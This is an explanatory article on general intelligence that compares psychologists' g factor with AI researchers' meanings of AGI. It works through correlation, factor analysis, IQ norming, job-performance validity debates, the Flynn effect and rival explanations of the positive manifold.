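# General intelligence: how it is defined and measured, and whether it transfers across tasks

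## What does it mean to call a mind or a machine generally intelligent?

General intelligence is the ability, or the set of abilities, that lets a mind do many kinds of mental work. Psychologists have studied it for more than a century, mostly by giving people batteries of tests and comparing the scores. Around 2000, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) adopted the phrase to describe the machine they hoped to build, one that could do more than a single task such as playing chess or recognising faces.

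Psychologists and AI researchers mean different things by "general intelligence". In psychology, "general" usually describes a pattern across people: those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Many AI researchers use it to mean the range of tasks that one system can do. Others mean the capacity to learn new tasks, even if the system can do very little now. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) draw the same distinctions and point out that the psychologists' measure describes a population and doesn't measure how general any individual member is.

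### Correlation

A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores go together, such as the same pupils' scores on a vocabulary test and an arithmetic test.

| Pupil | Vocabulary | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20 | 8 |
| Ben | 25 | 12 |
| Cara | 30 | 10 |
| Dev | 35 | 16 |
| Eve | 40 | 14 |

The averages are 30 and 12. Ann is 10 below average in vocabulary and 4 below in arithmetic, and multiplying those distances gives 40. Adding up the products for every pupil gives 40 + 0 + 0 + 20 + 20 = 80. The correlation is this total divided by the largest total that scores with this much spread could have produced. The squared distances add up to 250 on one test and 40 on the other, so the largest possible total is the square root of 250 × 40, or 100, and the correlation is 0.8. Points on a perfect rising line would give 1, and scores with no tendency to rise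 or fall together would give 0.

Real pupils show a weaker link. *Language and Mathematics Performance* (Geçici, Geçici and Kaya, 2026) pooled 12 meta-analyses (studies that combine earlier results) covering some 3.6 million student records, with some students counted more than once. The average result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.47 between language and mathematics, so differences in one account for a little over a fifth of the variance in the other. When all the tests in a battery correlate positively, psychologists call this a positive manifold. The general factor, or g, is the single statistical variable that best summarises it.

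### Each meaning without the others

If we timed pocket calculators with chips of different speeds on addition, multiplication and square roots, the fast ones would be fast at all three, so scores on the three tasks would correlate almost perfectly across calculators. Yet the calculators can only do arithmetic, and they can't learn.

A phone with fixed programs has breadth because it can translate a menu, plan a route and win at chess, though it learns nothing after it is made. If phone makers pick each program independently, a phone with a good translator is no more likely than any other to have a good chess program, so the correlation between translation and chess ability across phones is zero.

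A learning program has no skills before it is trained. If half of its copies spend a year learning chess and the other half spend a year learning French, the copies that play chess well will speak no French. Chess and French ability will therefore be strongly negatively correlated across the copies, even though each copy could have learned either.

Real people don't fit these invented examples as neatly, but the same reasoning applies to them. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that a population with a strong positive manifold, meaning that scores on different tests all correlate positively, can still contain a few extreme specialists.

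Breadth is also hard to measure, because the number of tasks a system can do depends on how one divides them up. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues avoid this problem by plotting an agent's success rate, ψ(h), against the difficulty h of the problems. Capability is the area under that curve, Ψ = ∫ψ(h)dh. Generality is high when the agent solves nearly every problem up to some level of difficulty and its success rate then falls steeply. An agent that solves every easy problem but no hard ones is therefore very general but not very capable. On puzzles that involve finding the next letter in a series, one human showed higher generality but lower capability than one program.

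However, whether more capable systems are also more general depends a good deal on how one grades difficulty. Among 419 programs that sort iris flowers by species, the more capable ones tended to be less general under one grading (a correlation of −0.32) and very slightly more general under another (0.11).

### Why correlation does not imply transfer

Suppose a teacher drilled the five pupils until each knew ten more words, while their arithmetic stayed the same. Each pupil's vocabulary would still be the same distance from the new average, so the correlation would still be exactly 0.8. It would also be 0.8 if the drilling had raised everyone's arithmetic by three marks. The correlation measures how the pupils compare with one another, so it doesn't measure transfer, which is a change in one skill that comes from training another.

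Two skills can correlate because they share causes. Better schooling would improve both, and so would better working memory, the capacity to hold and process information for a short time. Geçici and colleagues discuss working memory as one mechanism behind the link between language and mathematics. Drilling vocabulary may not change these shared causes.

Psychologists grade transfer by distance. Near transfer is improvement on tasks similar to the trained one, and far transfer is improvement on tasks unlike it, with no sharp line between them. *Oral language intervention in the late primary school years is effective* (Esposito, Lervag and Hulme, 2024) reports a trial in English primary schools that illustrates the difference. The researchers selected the 296 pupils aged eight and nine with the weakest spoken language in their classes, then randomly assigned half to a 20-week programme of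 vocabulary, storytelling and comprehension and half to ordinary lessons. Pupils on the programme gained 1.09 standard deviations (the usual unit for the spread of scores) more than the others on the words it taught. They gained 0.35 more on words it did not set out to teach and about 0.42 more on written composition. On timed sums, which the researchers had included as a check, expecting no effect, the difference was 0.07, too small to distinguish from zero.

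Some of the 0.35 may be the result of direct teaching, because the "untaught" words occurred in passages that the pupils heard, and pupils could ask what they meant. The arithmetic test was timed addition and subtraction, the part of mathematics that depends least on language. In *Disentangling the effects of working memory, language, parental education, and non-verbal intelligence*, children's vocabulary predicted how well they solved arithmetic word problems, but not how fluently they did simple calculations. *Comorbidity Between Math and Reading Problems* cites an experiment by Fuchs and colleagues in which teaching vocabulary and language helped with word problems. So teaching vocabulary need not improve arithmetic, but it could. Teaching calculation seems a more reliable way to improve calculation itself. In a study of 277 American first-graders described in *Interventions for children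 and adolescents with specific learning disability and co-occurring disorders*, pupils tutored in reading and mathematics outperformed those tutored in reading alone, with an effect size of 0.57.

Patterns across people can also be a poor guide to what goes on inside each of them. Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, had 101 young adults take nine tests of memory and speed on about 100 days each, to see whether a person's good days on one test were also good days on the others. Sometimes they were, but the pattern varied from person to person, and g was much weaker within people than between them. The researchers also removed long-run trends and tried to predict each person's daily scores from the correlations across people. For almost all the tests, this worked no better than guessing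 that person's own average. The study does not test transfer, because daily ups and downs are not training.

### Language models and benchmarks

Most of the AI systems at the centre of current arguments about general intelligence are language models. A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next fragment of a text is, and writes by repeatedly picking a fragment and adding it. Its behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values, which developers set in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts large amounts of data, and software adjusts the values to reduce its errors. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the software rewards the better attempts, such as computer code that passes its tests. OpenAI already used the first two stages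 for GPT-1, an early model. According to Longreads' *What OpenAI Really Wants* (2023), it pretrained the model on 7,000 unpublished books, many of them romance, fantasy and adventure, and then fine-tuned it on questions and answers from Quora. To compare models, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

A benchmark score can mislead under all three meanings. A model that answers questions on law and medicine has breadth, but it may have read about both in pretraining, in which case its answers reveal little about its capacity to learn. If it has seen the test questions themselves, the score may not even show breadth. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, therefore calls for keeping test questions private. A score can also depend on the harness, the software around a model that passes it the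 task and manages its memory and tools. The paper concedes that crediting a model with what its harness adds is a little like deciding that a person has become more intelligent on picking up a calculator. It still recommends testing the whole system, because companies often do not disclose the parts and outsiders may be unable to separate them.

### Where the term "AGI" came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. The paper warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could make military confrontation unstable. Gubrud used the term for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can do industrial or military work that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples include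 running a mine, flying an aeroplane and planning a battle.

The people who made the term popular did not know of Gubrud's paper. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel thought that title too controversial and asked friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, dates this to "2002 or so", while Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, give 2001. *Essentials of general intelligence* by Peter Voss (2002), a chapter written for the book, was already using the term in August 2002. It describes general intelligence as "the ability to learn anything". Gubrud had meant a machine that could do the work, whereas Voss meant one that could learn to do it, so the term has been ambiguous almost since it was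 coined.

Artificial general intelligence takes some of its inspiration from psychology. Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*, an introduction to the field, traces the concept to the g factor, and Goertzel considers the name's echo of g one of its strengths. The borrowing is odd because the g factor summarises differences among many people, and a single machine has no such differences. Goertzel also had a reservation about the word "general", because every real system will be better at some problems than at others.

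### A map of the definitions

Definitions have multiplied since, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts them along two axes. The first is whether a system can already do the tasks or can learn to do them. The second is the scope of the tasks, which ranges from anything at all to the important part of what humans can do.

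Several well-known definitions fit on this map. Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence in 2007 as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, meaning every environment a computer could simulate. The AI researcher François Chollet defines it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, with human intelligence as the point of comparison. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Going by their wording, these definitions fall roughly as follows.

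| Scope of tasks | Can do them | Can learn to do them |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | Legg and Hutter | Voss |
| Anything important | | Goldfeder and colleagues |
| Anything humans can do | Hassabis | Chollet |
| Anything important that humans can do | Gubrud; OpenAI | |

Goldfeder and colleagues propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which they define by the ability to learn. A system with this intelligence could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They do not call it general because they think human intelligence is itself specialised.

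Their main argument for defining intelligence as learning is that it provides a single measure, how fast a system masters a new task, whereas a definition based on what a system can do needs an ever longer list of tests. This argument has some force, but less than they suggest, because speed of learning also has to be measured on particular tasks, and someone has to choose them. The word "important" doesn't settle that choice, because they leave open whether it should mean economic value, social agreement or something else.

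Benchmark designers have to choose a definition of general intelligence, whether or not they discuss it. Fortune (2026) describes recent benchmarks as an attempt to replace vague talk of AGI with measurement. One of them, ARC-AGI-3, tests learning by putting AI systems in unfamiliar interactive environments where they must work out the goals themselves. Burnell and colleagues instead propose comparing systems with a sample of adults on ten mental faculties. Because learning is only one of the ten, their profile mainly measures breadth, and a system could do well on it while failing ARC-AGI-3.

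## How do psychologists measure general intelligence in people?

Psychologists have argued for a century about what the combined score from a battery of mental tests represents, and a few think the individual test scores are too different to combine.

### Rival definitions

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even when the subjects had little in common. He proposed that every mental test draws on one general factor, g, plus something specific to that test. In the 1930s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone analysed a larger collection of tests and instead described seven primary abilities, including verbal comprehension, number, memory and reasoning. Thurstone at first saw no need for g, but the primary abilities also correlate with one another, and most psychologists now accept both these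 abilities and a general factor.

Gottfredson's *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (1994) gives a widely quoted definition of intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly and learning from experience. Gottfredson wrote the statement during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book about intelligence and inequality in America. When she reprinted it in 1997, she reported that she had invited 131 academics to sign and 52 had done so. Of the 48 who declined, seven thought the statement did not represent the mainstream, and four disputed the idea of general intelligence itself. This is wide support among the people she asked, but only a rough guide to what the field thought of the definition, because she chose whom to invite and the statement makes 25 claims, some of them about race.

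Howard Gardner of Harvard rejects the idea that intelligence is a single ability. He lists eight intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, visual-spatial, bodily-kinaesthetic, musical, interpersonal, intrapersonal (understanding oneself) and naturalistic (understanding the natural world). Part of his evidence is that brain damage can destroy one ability and spare others. Waterhouse (2023), in *Why multiple intelligences theory is a neuromyth*, calls for standard tests of each intelligence, proof that the scores are independent, and evidence of a distinct brain network for each. Gardner and a colleague once wrote that significant correlations among the intelligences would invalidate their supposed independence. Visser and colleagues later tested 200 people on all eight and found that most scores correlated.

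Gardner replied that their tests all relied on language and logic. That could raise the correlations, but it is hard to check because he has chosen not to develop tests himself. On his website, Multiple Intelligences Oasis, he writes that he cannot take seriously a test that claims to determine a person's potential. Waterhouse also describes a study of 294 children that used assessment tasks from Gardner's own approach. Scores on those tasks shared a single factor, which counts against independent intelligences. But that factor was separate from the one behind the children's conventional test scores, which is also a problem for the idea of g.

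Some of Gardner's defenders cite brain research. *Multiple Intelligences in Teaching and Education* describes a project that matched more than 500 studies of brain function to the skills in his eight intelligences. Waterhouse objects that each brain network serves many functions. And even if musical tasks activate a characteristic set of regions, people who are good at music could still tend to be good at mathematics.

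Robert Sternberg, another American psychologist, divides intelligence into analytical, creative and practical kinds, and thinks that conventional tests mostly measure the analytical kind. His critics want evidence that practical intelligence is more than know-how learned in a particular job, and that it predicts success among people with the same g. Sternberg points to studies such as his Rainbow Project, in which adding tests of creative and practical skill to admission tests improved predictions of American students' college grades. However, colleges have already selected their students partly for g, and Gottfredson argues in *g Theory* that g dominates prediction except in groups like this, whose members differ little in it.

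### A factor analysis by hand

Factor analysis explains the correlations among many scores by a few unobserved variables. Suppose a large group of people takes three tests: vocabulary, matrices (choosing the figure that completes a pattern) and mental rotation. The scores correlate as follows.

| Pair of tests | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary and matrices | 0.56 |
| Vocabulary and rotation | 0.48 |
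| Matrices and rotation | 0.42 |

In Spearman's model, each score is a multiple of the person's g plus a part specific to the test. If we express everything in standard deviations from the average:

- vocabulary = a × g + specific part
- matrices = b × g + specific part
- rotation = c × g + specific part

The numbers a, b and c, called loadings, describe how strongly each test is related to g. The model assumes that the specific parts don't correlate with g or with each other. Two tests can then correlate only through g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings, so ab = 0.56, ac = 0.48 and bc = 0.42.

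To find a, we multiply the first two products and divide by the last, which cancels b and c:

a² = (ab × ac) / bc = (0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64

So a is 0.8. Then b = 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.7, and c = 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6. As a check, 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that the factor explains. Here the shares are 64%, 49% and 36%, so g explains just under half the variance on average. The rest comes from specific skills and from chance, such as lucky guesses.

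The perfect fit is not evidence for g, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. Adding a fourth test makes it possible to check the model. Suppose spelling correlates 0.35 with matrices and 0.30 with rotation. Both correlations imply that spelling has a loading of 0.5, so it should correlate 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 with vocabulary. If the actual correlation is 0.60, spelling and vocabulary must share something besides g, presumably knowledge of words, and the model needs a verbal factor as well. With dozens of tests, no set of loadings fits exactly, so a computer looks for the closest match. Even a very close match doesn't show what causes the correlations.

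### Narrow, broad and general abilities

The psychologist John Carroll reanalysed hundreds of factor-analytic studies and published a three-level model in 1993. Psychologists later merged it with Raymond Cattell and John Horn's work to form the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, or CHC theory.

| Level | Abilities |
|---|---|
| General | g |
| Broad | Fluid ability, crystallised ability, short-term memory, processing speed, visual processing, auditory processing and others |
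| Narrow | Vocabulary knowledge, memory span, finding the rule in a series, and many more |

Fluid ability is how well someone solves unfamiliar problems by reasoning, as in a matrices test. Crystallised ability is how well they use acquired knowledge and skill, as in a test of vocabulary or general knowledge. A chess beginner who works out a good move from the rules relies mostly on fluid ability, while an expert who recognises the position relies mostly on crystallised ability.

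Whether fluid or crystallised ability is closer to g depends on whether one compares broad abilities or single tests. Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues (2026), in *More than "just 1 g"?*, point out that fluid ability is often statistically indistinguishable from g, yet among single tests, those of vocabulary and knowledge usually have the highest g loadings. Both can be true because, in a hierarchical model, a test's g loading is its loading on a broad ability multiplied by that ability's loading on g. If a matrices test loads 0.67 on fluid ability and fluid ability loads 1.0 on g, the test's g loading is 0.67. If a vocabulary test loads 0.9 on crystallised ability and crystallised ability loads 0.9 on g, the test's g loading is 0.81. Vocabulary tests may load more highly on their broad ability because a list of words samples what someone has learned better than one kind of puzzle samples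 all reasoning.

### How test makers construct an IQ score

An IQ test is a battery, usually of about a dozen short tests. Before selling it, the publisher gives it to a large sample of people of different ages, chosen to resemble the population. Their results are the norms. A new test-taker's score depends on how far they are from the average for their own age:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (person's total − average for their age) / (standard deviation for their age)

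Suppose 30-year-olds average 240 points in total, with a standard deviation of 30. A 30-year-old with 270 points is one standard deviation above average and has an IQ of 115, higher than about 84% of people that age. If 75-year-olds average 210 points with the same standard deviation, a 75-year-old with the same 270 points has an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of people that age.

An IQ score ranks people without giving an amount of intelligence, much as someone could learn that they are taller than 84% of people their age without learning their height. A person with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70, and if everybody's reasoning improved equally, new norms would put the average back at 100. Gottfredson, who defends the tests, concedes in *g Theory* that the scores do not describe what people at each level can do.

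Adults' rankings on cognitive tests are fairly stable over time. Breit et al. (2024), in *Stability of Cognitive Abilities*, combined 205 studies that tested a total of 87,408 people more than once. For 20-year-olds tested again after five years, the average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.76. The correlation was much lower for preschool children, so a test at age four is a weak guide to a child's later rank.

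### Whether different batteries find the same g

g would be of little interest if it depended heavily on which tests were in the battery. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004) checked this in *Just one g*, using 436 adults, mostly twins raised apart and their relatives and spouses. The participants had taken 42 tests from three batteries designed by different teams. One battery emphasised verbal knowledge and finding rules, another non-verbal reasoning, and the third, a standard IQ test called the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, was more balanced. The researchers extracted a separate g from each battery, and the three factors correlated 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00 with one another. Ordinary total scores would agree less closely, because the model removes the effects of specific skills and chance errors from the factors.

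The single tests varied a good deal in how strongly they were related to g.

| Test | Task | g loading |
|---|---|---|
| Pedigrees | Work out relationships in a family tree | 0.85 |
| Vocabulary (Wechsler) | Define words | 0.81 |
| Numerical ability | Calculate with fractions, decimals and roots | 0.75 |
| Raven's matrices | Choose the figure that completes a pattern | 0.67 |
| Similarities (Wechsler) | Explain how two things are alike | 0.63 |
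| Card rotations | Match a rotated shape | 0.44 |
| Lines and dots | Trace a path through a grid | 0.31 |

Johnson and colleagues estimate that g accounts for perhaps half of the variability in mental ability, much as in the worked example. They stress that the rest isn't just noise, because the abilities outside g also correlate from one test battery to another.

Later studies mostly agree. *Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the comparison with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries. The correlations were at least 0.95, except for those involving a battery of four similar matrices tests, where the lowest was 0.77. *Are the General Factors From Different Child And Adolescent Intelligence Tests* (2013) reports three correlations above 0.95 and two of 0.89 and 0.92 in children. So the choice of tests hardly matters unless the battery is narrow.

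### What the scores predict

IQ scores predict success in school well. Kaufman et al. (2012) extracted one general factor from children's mental tests and another from their tests of reading, mathematics and other school subjects, and the two correlated 0.83 on average. Part of this correlation is expected, because both kinds of test include things that children learn at school.

The evidence on job performance is more disputed. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated its correlation with general mental ability at 0.51, which remained the standard figure for two decades. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered the estimate to 0.31. At that correlation, ability would account for about 10% of the variance in performance (the square of the correlation) instead of 26%.

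Most of the disagreement is about a correction for what statisticians call range restriction. An employer can only measure the performance of people it has hired. If it hired the applicants with the highest test scores, its employees will differ little in ability, and the correlation between ability and performance will be lower among them than it would be among all applicants. Researchers try to undo this with a formula:

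corrected r = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among employees, and U is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of employees' scores. Hunter's data implied that employees had 0.67 times the spread of the comparison group, so U was about 1.5. With that value, a correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.42.

*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett and colleagues, 2023) argues that this correction was usually too large. About 80% of the studies tested people who already had the job and whom the employer had generally chosen by means other than the test, so selection would have narrowed their range of test scores only slightly. Yet earlier researchers had corrected all the studies by an amount estimated from the minority that tested applicants before hiring.

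Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, reply that an older review found nearly the same uncorrected correlation in studies that tested applicants (0.23) as in studies that tested current employees (0.21). This suggests that the range of scores was about equally narrow in both. The point is fair but not decisive, because applicants may also try harder on a test than employees do, which could hide a difference in range. In *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, Sackett and colleagues tell other critics that they support making the correction when the necessary information exists, but that the original studies often do not report how the employees were hired.

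Cucina and Hayes's stronger objection is that most of these studies measure performance by supervisors' ratings. Supervisors may not see much of an employee's work, and may like some employees more than others. When researchers watch people do the job, for instance by having soldiers carry out set tasks, ability predicts performance better. In one set of Hunter's data, ability correlated 0.49 with such hands-on tests and 0.27 with supervisors' ratings. Sackett and colleagues answer that hands-on tests show what people can do at their best, whereas employers also care about how people perform on an ordinary day, including how well they work with others. Both sides could be right, since they are predicting different things.

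More recent data support a low correlation with ratings of overall performance. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2024) pools 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and gives a correlation of 0.16 before correction and 0.22 after. Steel and Fariborzi (2024), in *A longitudinal meta-analysis of range restriction estimates*, also find a steep fall over time. They attribute it to education, because employers now demand degrees, which makes applicants for a given job more alike in ability than they used to be. If so, ability may matter as much as ever for doing the work, but employers learn less from testing for it. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) have since defended the use of the tests for hiring and admissions.

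### Rising scores and measurement invariance

For most of the twentieth century, average IQ test scores rose by roughly three points a decade in many countries. Psychologists call this the Flynn effect, after the political scientist James Flynn, who documented it in the 1980s. In a few countries, including Norway and Denmark, scores have since stopped rising or have fallen.

Because average scores rise over time, old norms produce IQs that are too high. The adults in Johnson and colleagues' study had an average IQ of 118.5 on the Wechsler test, but they took it between 1979 and 2000, and its norms dated from 1955. At three points a decade, the age of the norms alone would add between 7 and 13 points to that average. Publishers therefore collect new norms periodically.

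By today's norms, the average person of a century ago would score about 70 on an IQ test, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability, but few psychologists take that score at face value. Doing so assumes measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same thing in the same way in the groups compared. Under invariance, people with the same ability can expect the same score, whichever group they belong to.

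Researchers can check this with factor analysis. If two generations differ only in g, their average scores on each test should differ in proportion to that test's g loading. In the worked example, a rise of half a standard deviation in g would raise vocabulary by 0.40 standard deviations, matrices by 0.35 and rotation by 0.30. Real gains do not fit this pattern. On the Wechsler test for children, Flynn found that Americans gained about 24 points on similarities between 1947 and 2002, but only about 4 on vocabulary and 2 on arithmetic. Vocabulary has a higher g loading than similarities, at least among Johnson and colleagues' adults, so a rise in g alone should have raised vocabulary more.

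In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues tested for invariance between generations in five data sets from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia, and found that it failed in all of them. One likely reason is that people have become more used to the kind of thinking some tests require. A child today who is asked how a dog and a rabbit are alike will probably say that both are mammals, which earns full marks. A child in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, an answer that earns no marks even if the child reasoned just as well. Some of the gain may still be a real improvement in reasoning, but the total score can't show how much.

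A test that is not invariant between generations may still be invariant between other groups. Kaufman et al. found that their tests generally had the same loadings in children of different ages, from about five to nineteen. Each comparison needs its own check, including comparisons between ethnic groups living at the same time. Gottfredson's 1994 statement defends the tests against the charge of racial bias on the ground that scores predict equally accurately for all native-born, English-speaking Americans. But a test can have equal predictive accuracy without invariance, or invariance without equal predictive accuracy.

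## Why do people's scores on different mental tests rise and fall together?

The simplest explanation of the positive manifold is that people differ in a general ability that they use in every test. The three main alternative explanations don't assume a general ability.

All four explanations are compatible with treating g as a statistical summary. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, point out that when every correlation in a battery of tests is positive, the algebra of factor analysis guarantees a general factor. Finding g therefore adds no evidence beyond the correlations themselves. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, calls this summary psychometric g and distinguishes it from psychological g, a real capacity that would cause the correlations.

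### One common cause

Spearman thought that g reflected a kind of mental energy. Arthur Jensen, an American psychologist and a leading defender of g, denied that it was a mental process such as learning or memory. He suggested that it was a property affecting all such processes, perhaps their speed. Similarly, in the pocket calculators imagined earlier, a fast chip speeds up every kind of sum, though no part of the calculator is a "general arithmetic" unit.

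Researchers have so far found only partial candidates for this property. According to Kovacs and Conway, scores on very simple mental tasks correlate with IQ at less than 0.30, and the condition of the brain's white matter (the fibres connecting its regions) explains about 10% of the variance in g. Fluid ability correlates almost perfectly with g, but psychologists infer it from the same kind of test scores, so it needs explaining too.

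### Many small processes

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a positive manifold can appear without a general cause. He supposed that the mind contains many small, independent processes, which he called bonds, and that each test draws on a random sample of them.

Suppose there are 100 processes, and that being strong in one says nothing about a person's strength in another. A test score is the sum of a person's strengths in 50 processes picked at random, and a second test picks its own 50. Each process has a one-in-two chance of being in the first test and a one-in-two chance of being in the second, so on average the tests share 25. Only the shared processes can make the scores go together. If all the processes vary equally, then:

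correlation = shared processes / √(processes in test 1 × processes in test 2) = 25 / √(50 × 50) = 0.5

The overlap varies by chance, but it will usually be between 20 and 30, which gives correlations between 0.4 and 0.6.

More generally, if one test draws on a share p of the pool and another on a share q, their correlation is on average √p × √q. Spearman's model also gives the correlation as a product of one number for each test, its loading. In the earlier worked example, the vocabulary, matrices and rotation tests had loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Tests that drew on 64%, 49% and 36% of Thomson's pool would produce the same correlations. Kovacs and Conway quote a 2009 proof by Bartholomew and colleagues that "there is no statistical means of distinguishing between the two" models.

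Other evidence does count against Thomson's version. If he were right, a test's g loading would depend only on how many processes it used, yet some very narrow tests have high loadings. Similar tests should also share more processes than dissimilar ones, and so correlate more strongly. But repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards, while searching a picture and searching one's memory correlate strongly.

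### Abilities that help each other grow

In 2006 van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed that abilities start out unrelated and come to correlate because each helps the others develop. A child with a better short-term memory, for instance, can learn better strategies, and better strategies make short-term memory more efficient. They call this mutualism, after the ecological term for species that benefit each other, and adapt an equation from ecology:

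growth of ability i = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of the ability and aᵢ sets how fast it grows. Kᵢ is the level it would reach alone, which may depend on the brain systems behind it. Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps ability i. Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, which happens when:

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

Each ability ends up at its own limit plus a boost from all the others. The researchers simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. The limits averaged 3 and were independent of one another, and every M was 0.05. With boosts from the 15 other abilities, the average final level is 12 (3 + 15 × 0.05 × 12 = 12). The final abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a model with a single general factor fitted them well. When every M was set to zero, the correlations disappeared.

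Two simulated people can have the same high g for different reasons. One may have an unusually high limit for memory that raised all their other abilities, and the other may have an unusually high limit for language that did the same.

### A shared bottleneck

Kovacs and Conway's own explanation, process overlap theory, is newer but similar to Thomson's. They think that many kinds of tests draw on the same executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind, ignoring distractions and suppressing a tempting answer. One of their examples asks for the next number in the series 2, 4, 8, with the options 9, 12, 14 and 20. Most people first think of 16, which is not an option. They have to drop the doubling rule and notice that the gaps could be 2, 4 and 6, which gives 14. A puzzle about shapes or words can require the same suppression. Burgoyne (2022) explains that tests with similar content form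 clusters because they also share more specific processes.

In Thomson's model strengths add up, so a strong process can make up for a weak one. In process overlap theory this works only within a domain, such as verbal or executive processes. Across domains, the chances of success multiply. Suppose a verbal problem needs one executive step and one verbal step:

| Chance of passing the executive step | Success with strong verbal skill (0.9) | Success with weaker verbal skill (0.5) |
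|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

Verbal skill makes a difference of 36 percentage points in the first row but only 12 in the second. When executive processes are weak, they cause most of the errors on every test, so scores on different tests should correlate more strongly.

Experiments by John Duncan and colleagues show what this bottleneck might look like. People watched two streams of letters and digits and read out the letters on one side, until a plus or minus sign indicated which side to watch next. Nearly everyone with a fluid IQ below 85 ignored the sign, and hardly anyone above 100 did. Those who ignored it could still repeat the instruction afterwards, and they performed normally if someone pointed out their errors after each trial.

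The theory also predicts that g will be weaker in higher-scoring groups. Kovacs and Conway treat this as an established finding, but van der Maas and colleagues say studies have not replicated it consistently. Recent Austrian evidence is mixed. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that between 2005 and 2018 scores rose and the positive manifold weakened. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* found no weakening among air force pilots and air traffic controllers, whose scores rose on 11 of 12 subtests between 1992 and 2016. This group was already well above average, so executive processes may never have limited its members' scores much. But that explanation was devised after the results were known, and a change in schooling could also have weakened the correlations in the general population.

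In process overlap theory, g is an index, like socioeconomic status, which summarises a person's income, education and occupation without causing them. Kovacs and Conway redefine IQ similarly in *What Is IQ?*. Gottfredson sees less conflict between process overlap theory and g theory, as shown by the title of her reply, *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory* (2016).

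### What each explanation predicts

The theorists have not spelled out every prediction, so some of these are simply what their explanations seem to imply.

| Explanation | Development | Brain damage | Genes | Training one ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Tests correlate as soon as the cause affects them | Damage to the cause lowers all scores | Many variants affect all tests through g | No wider gain unless the cause changes |
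| Sampling | Tests correlate whenever they share processes | Damage anywhere has general effects | A variant affects every test that uses its process | Gains on tests that share the trained processes |
| Mutualism | Correlations start near zero and grow | One ability can suffer alone | Effects on one ability spread to others over time | Gains spread, perhaps weakly |
| Process overlap | Correlations depend on how executive processes mature | Broad losses follow damage to executive areas | Variants that affect executive processes have the broadest effects | Broad gains only if executive processes improve |

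### Brain damage and brain size

Some brain injuries impair verbal ability and spare spatial ability, while others do the reverse. Kovacs and Conway consider this strong evidence against a single ability that people use in every test. It is weaker evidence against Jensen's version, because an injury that impairs one ability need not slow the whole brain. The injuries also count against Thomson's view that each test draws on processes from all over the brain. Mutualism can explain them, since two abilities that helped each other grow in childhood may work separately in adults.

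Process overlap theory predicts that damage to the frontal and parietal regions that support executive processes should impair the widest range of abilities. In 2010, Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues compared patients with damage in different parts of the brain. For the same amount of damage, the predicted loss of fluid IQ was 6.5 times as large in particular frontal and parietal regions as elsewhere. Each of these regions contributed separately, which suggests several mechanisms rather than one.

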